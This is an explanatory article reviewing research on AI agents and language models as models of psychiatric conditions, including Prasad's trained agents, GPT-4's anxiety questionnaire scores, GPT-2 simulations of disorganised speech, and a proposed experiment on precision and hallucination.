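| Addiction | Lasting bonus on a "drug" square | Share of time on that square | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Shock on the short route | Distance from the shock | 2.20 | 5.76 |

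The study included 1,375 runs, usually ten for each setting. Prasad acknowledges that these results mainly confirm that the parameters work. An agent penalised for every forward move will stop moving, which resembles depression only in that respect. Still, the anxious behaviour depended on danger. When Prasad applied equal penalties at moments unrelated to danger, the agents hardly avoided it.

After Prasad removed the parameters and continued training, mania, checking and addiction disappeared. In the anxiety and post-traumatic stress groups, agents took the route they had learned to avoid an average of only 20 per cent of the time. Each group had five agents, and the reported average and margin of error match what one full recovery and four failures would produce. An agent that always takes the safe route can't learn that the other route has become harmless.

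Prasad then imitated exposure therapy by penalising the safe route and gradually withdrawing the penalty. Agents modelling anxiety chose the feared route in 93 per cent of cases, and those modelling post-traumatic stress in 90 per cent, even after the penalty had gone. Offering them a reward for reaching the feared route had not worked, because they never went there to collect it.

Avoidance is another way to explain a belief that resists correction. In the predictive account, contrary evidence has little weight, whereas Prasad's agents never encounter it. The agents learn from errors in predicted reward, but they don't represent how reliable a sensory signal is. A therapist could test which explanation fits a patient by presenting the evidence without waiting for the patient to approach what they fear. The belief should then change if avoidance was maintaining it, but change little if the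 patient gives the evidence too little weight.

An agent can also be impulsive without holding a false belief. In Prasad's task, a reward of 0.5 is about three steps away and a reward of 1 is about nine steps away. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$, the two are equally attractive when $0.5\gamma^3=\gamma^9$, or $\gamma\approx0.89$. An agent with a lower $\gamma$ prefers the near reward even if it knows exactly where both are.

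Agents with a parameter set to produce mania died in 70 to 82 per cent of episodes. Also setting a second parameter to make them impulsive reduced this to zero, because reaching the danger took several steps and impulsive agents did not plan that far ahead. Prasad predicts that impulsivity will also make manic risk-taking less deadly in people.

Prasad also maps the seven states by their behaviour and describes mania as the mirror image of anxiety, but the paper's own coordinates place the two roughly at right angles. Anxiety scores 0 for pursuing reward and 1 for avoiding threat, while mania scores 1 and −0.2. Prasad has not compared any of the states with data from people or animals.

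### When an induced state counts as evidence

In 2026, Wekenborg and colleagues proposed testing psychological treatments on language models before patients. Partly in response, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) set out three criteria for treating a machine's state as evidence about a human disorder.

The cause criterion is met if the machine's history produced the change. The best test is to compare the machine with an identical copy that did not have that history, which is impossible with a person. Researchers should also record whether the change affects what the machine can do, what it tends to do or only a questionnaire score, and whether it persists after a restart. The avoidance in Prasad's agents persists because it is in their weights, whereas a new conversation would have removed the change in Lee and colleagues' models.

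The alternatives criterion requires researchers to rule out every explanation of the change other than a process shared with people. The change might come from the wording of a test, general damage to the network, or a fictional character the model learned to imitate. For language models, Schulz and Scheuber consider extrapolation from training text the most important alternative. That text describes how people react to trauma and includes the questionnaires psychologists use to measure the reaction.

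The correspondence criterion requires a match with one theory of the human process and not with its rivals. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate it with learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape from shocks they could have ended. For decades, the standard explanation was that the dogs had learned their actions made no difference. Passivity could also be an animal's default response to prolonged shock, which the animal suppresses once it learns that it has control. Both theories predict the same behaviour in ordinary shock experiments.

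In 2005, Amat and colleagues tested whether passivity is learned or is the default by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to end shocks. The rats still learned to end the shocks, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Because they had been able to end the shocks, they had no reason to learn helplessness, so the result favours passivity as the default. This kind of test also limits how freely modellers can adjust precision to fit any result, because they have to state each theory's prediction before the intervention.

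### GPT-4's anxiety scores

The best-known example of an induced state is in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a clinical questionnaire with 20 statements, such as "I am tense". Scores range from 20 to 80, and 45 or more indicates high anxiety in people. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 when given the questionnaire alone. Its average rose to 67.8 when a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or an ambush, preceded each statement, and fell to 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the story.

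Ben-Zion and colleagues call the model's anxiety a metaphor, but they also suggest that relaxation texts could help manage the emotional states of chatbots used in mental health care. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 gave the answers its training text makes likely after such a story.

To test this, Schulz and Scheuber gave the texts to three models from other developers (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) and asked each what a person who had read them would score. All three predicted the direction and size of the rise and the fall, but they did not reproduce the score for every text.

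A result that two explanations predict equally well is not evidence for one over the other. Suppose a researcher gives odds of 1 to 4 that GPT-4 had a state resembling anxiety rather than just continuing the text. If the scores had a probability of 0.9 under each explanation, the odds are still 1 to 4 after the experiment. The scores are therefore not evidence that GPT-4 had such a state, or that it lacked one.

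All three models reported no knowledge of the study, but it may still have been in their training data. Claude's own score also fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber treat this larger drop as a reason to study what happens inside Claude, not as evidence of a state.

The same doubt applies to treatments given as text. In the experiments by Wekenborg and colleagues, a mindfulness exercise lowered models' ratings of negative emotions. It also lowered them by more than half in models that had not been put into an emotional state.

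Forecasting works only if another model can read the text that induced the state. For a state trained into the weights, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the same model before that training, with the training examples or a description of them in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the change could come from reading about the training. If it behaves differently, and has shown on another task that it can use such a description, then training added something that reading did not.

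### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied the three criteria to 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or induced a comparable state in one. Most compared the machine with an identical copy, but many recorded only a questionnaire score or other output. Eleven of the 43 studies met the cause criterion in full and 25 in part.

None of the studies of machines trained on text tested for extrapolation with a forecast or a told copy. In nine of the 43 studies, extrapolation could not explain the results, either because the agent had never learned from text or because every condition received the same input. In thirteen, the study's own data supported an alternative explanation. A description or an instruction alone usually reproduced at least part of the effect.

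Three studies set a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive:

- Chalmers and colleagues tested the idea that depression comes from lost connections between neurons against theories based on reward. They counted the resulting symptoms instead of working out beforehand what each account predicted.
- A preprint by Schulz compared two accounts of learned helplessness in pairs of identical language models. Both models in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but the rewards depended on the actions of only one. That model later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The study had no told copy, so extrapolation remains possible.
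- The third study compared two accounts of disorganised speech.

Claude Opus 5.5 rated the studies, and GPT-6 Astra rated them again without seeing the first ratings. The two models agreed on the overall classification of 41 studies but agreed less well on the alternatives criterion, and no person has checked the ratings. Schulz and Scheuber also judged their own work by including the preprint. These are reasons to treat the exact counts with caution. The absence of forecasts and told copies is easier to verify because it depends less on judgement.

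### Two ways to disorganise speech

The study of disorganised speech comes closest to testing a predictive account. Some people with psychosis jump between loosely related ideas or drift off the subject, which psychiatrists call formal thought disorder. *Theory-Driven Analysis of Natural Language Processing Measures of Thought Disorder* (Fradkin, Nour and Dolan, 2023) used GPT-2 to compare two explanations. The first is that context of any kind has too little influence on word choice. The second is that people lose track of the wider context and rely too much on what they have just said.

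Fradkin and colleagues imitated the general weakness by raising GPT-2's sampling temperature from 1 to as much as 5, which made unlikely words more probable. They imitated the loss of wider context by reducing the number of preceding tokens the model could use from 200 to as few as 3. They generated 400 short narratives from each of six openings, varying the temperature in half and the number of usable tokens in the other half.

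When an agent had a short memory, one narrative it produced began with going to the bathroom in the morning, moved on to not wanting to be alone, and then turned to how to use something the agent never named. Each step followed from the last few words, but the narrative lost its original subject.

Two of the researchers, both experienced in assessing patients with psychosis, rated 249 narratives without knowing which change had produced them. The team also measured how far apart words or sentences were in meaning. Software represents each word or sentence as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The distance between two arrows at an angle $\theta$ is $1-\cos\theta$, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

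| Measure | Higher temperature | Shorter memory |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring words | Increased | Decreased |
| Distance between neighbouring sentences | Increased | Decreased at first, then increased |
| Speed of drift from the opening | No increase | Increased |
| Correlation with clinicians' ratings of loose associations | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Correlation with clinicians' ratings of drifting off the subject | 0.37 | 0.68 |

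The effect of memory on sentences changed direction because, with a span of 11 to 20 tokens, GPT-2's context contained little more than the previous sentence, and its output stayed close to that sentence. With 3 to 10 tokens, the context no longer contained even that sentence.

Neither a higher temperature nor a shorter memory accounts for all the evidence from patients. Studies have repeatedly found looser links between words in schizophrenia, especially in structured tasks such as naming members of a category. Of the two changes, only a higher temperature produces this. Other studies have found that patients' words are unusually close in meaning, which fits a shorter memory but contradicts a higher temperature. Greater distances in meaning between sentences do not distinguish the two explanations, because either change can produce them.

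Schulz and Scheuber therefore conclude that the results match neither account alone. Fradkin and colleagues consider the memory account broadly consistent with earlier findings and suggest that the two faults may occur together, but they did not fit either version of the model to patients' speech. The memory account is also hard to refute with group averages, because a mild and a severe impairment can have opposite effects on the distance between sentences.

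The memory account resembles a predictive theory of thought disorder. *A Hierarchical Generative Framework of Language Processing* proposes that the symptom comes partly from a breakdown in the circuit linking a speaker's overall message to individual words. In predictive terms, the message no longer constrains which words come next. But shortening GPT-2's memory removes the earlier text, whereas lowering the precision of that text would leave it available and reduce its influence.

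Context-aware decoding could imitate lower precision if it compared the full text with a short span and shrank the difference between the scores instead of exaggerating it:

$$z_i=z_i^{\text{short}}+\beta\,\big(z_i^{\text{full}}-z_i^{\text{short}}\big).$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives the ordinary model, and $\beta=0$ gives the model with a short memory. Suppose a word that suits the subject scores 2 with the full text and 0 with the short span, while a word that only fits the previous phrase scores 1 in both cases. The model chooses the suitable word with a probability of 0.73 at $\beta=1$ and 0.38 at $\beta=0.25$. With the full text, raising the temperature to 2 would lower this probability only from 0.73 to 0.62, and no temperature could make the other word more likely than the suitable one. Fitting both $\beta$ and temperature to transcripts of speech would show which of them differs between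 patients and healthy speakers.

Even if GPT-2 fit people's speech well, it would describe only what they say. *Latent mechanisms of language disorganization relate to specific dimensions of psychopathology* points out that people with disorganised thoughts can sometimes hide them by regulating their speech. GPT-2 has no separate stage that could filter out an odd association.

### An experiment on precision

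The conditioned-hallucination experiments did not settle whether people who hear voices give too much weight to expectations or too little to sound. An experiment on artificial agents could test whether either fault is enough to produce the symptom. The main hypothesis would be that an agent with unreliable hearing learns to give sound low precision, and so later reports tones that are not there. The false reports could also arise because the agent learns to expect a tone more strongly, or simply because it becomes more willing to answer yes.

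The subject would be a small neural network with no built-in term for precision and no training on text. It hears noise that may contain a tone, sometimes after a light that makes a tone more likely, and earns a reward for reporting correctly whether a tone was present. After this basic training, researchers make three identical copies and continue training them on the same tones and lights:

- The noisy copy hears heavily degraded sound.
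- The clear copy hears good sound.
- The low-reward copy also hears good sound, but the researchers withhold rewards at random so that it earns no more than the noisy copy.

The researchers then reset all three copies' temporary activity, so that only the weights carry anything over, and test them on identical sounds without feedback. The equation from the "coat" and "goat" test applies here if $s$ runs from 0 for noise alone to 1 for a clear tone. With one added term, the probability $p$ of reporting a tone should follow

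$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln O+\pi_s\left(s-\tfrac12\right)+b,$$

where $b$ is a bias towards answering yes. Suppose that in the clear copy the precision $\pi_s$ is 10, $b$ is 0, and the prior odds $O$ are 4 to 1 after the light and even without it. Each account can explain why the noisy copy reports a tone in 60 per cent of silent trials after the light, but their other predictions differ.

| Trial | Clear copy | Lower precision ($\pi_s=2$) | Stronger expectation after the light | Bias towards yes ($b=4$) |
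|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tone, light | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No tone, no light | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Halfway sound, light | 0.80 | 0.80 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| Halfway sound, no light | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Lower precision should increase false reports in silence but leave answers to the halfway sound unchanged. A stronger expectation should change the answers only after the light, and a bias towards yes should raise the probability of a yes in every row.

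As in the proposed test of speech recognisers, the researchers would also intervene inside the noisy copy, shifting any activity that tracks noise to its level for clear sound. If the precision account is right, the copy should less often report a tone when there is none, and the light should still change the log-odds by the same amount. This result would also show that the copy had encoded the sound but given it too little weight, because a later adjustment could not restore information the network had already lost. If the activity that tracks noise also carries other information, this part of the test would be inconclusive.

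Comparing the noisy and clear copies would meet the cause criterion. Researchers could measure how long the change lasts by counting how many clear-sound trials the noisy copy needs to recover. Because the network never learned from text, it could not be repeating descriptions of hallucinations. The low-reward copy would show whether fewer rewards alone cause the change. An unrelated task would test for general damage, and new pitches and swapped response buttons would show whether the effect is tied to particular sounds or responses. To meet the correspondence criterion, the noisy copy would have to match the precision column and respond to the internal intervention as that account predicts.

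A language model could do a similar task with a software tool that gives unreliable readings. The test would also need a copy of the model that is told the tool is unreliable, because the model's training text already describes how people react to faulty instruments.

If the noisy copy met all three criteria, unreliable input would be enough to produce conditioned hallucinations in this network. Researchers could then give people who hear voices the same halfway sounds, with and without the light, to see whether their answers fit the same column. If the noisy copy's responses matched the clear copy's as soon as the sound improved, unreliable input would not have left a lasting change, and the account would need another cause for hallucinations that persist when hearing is good.
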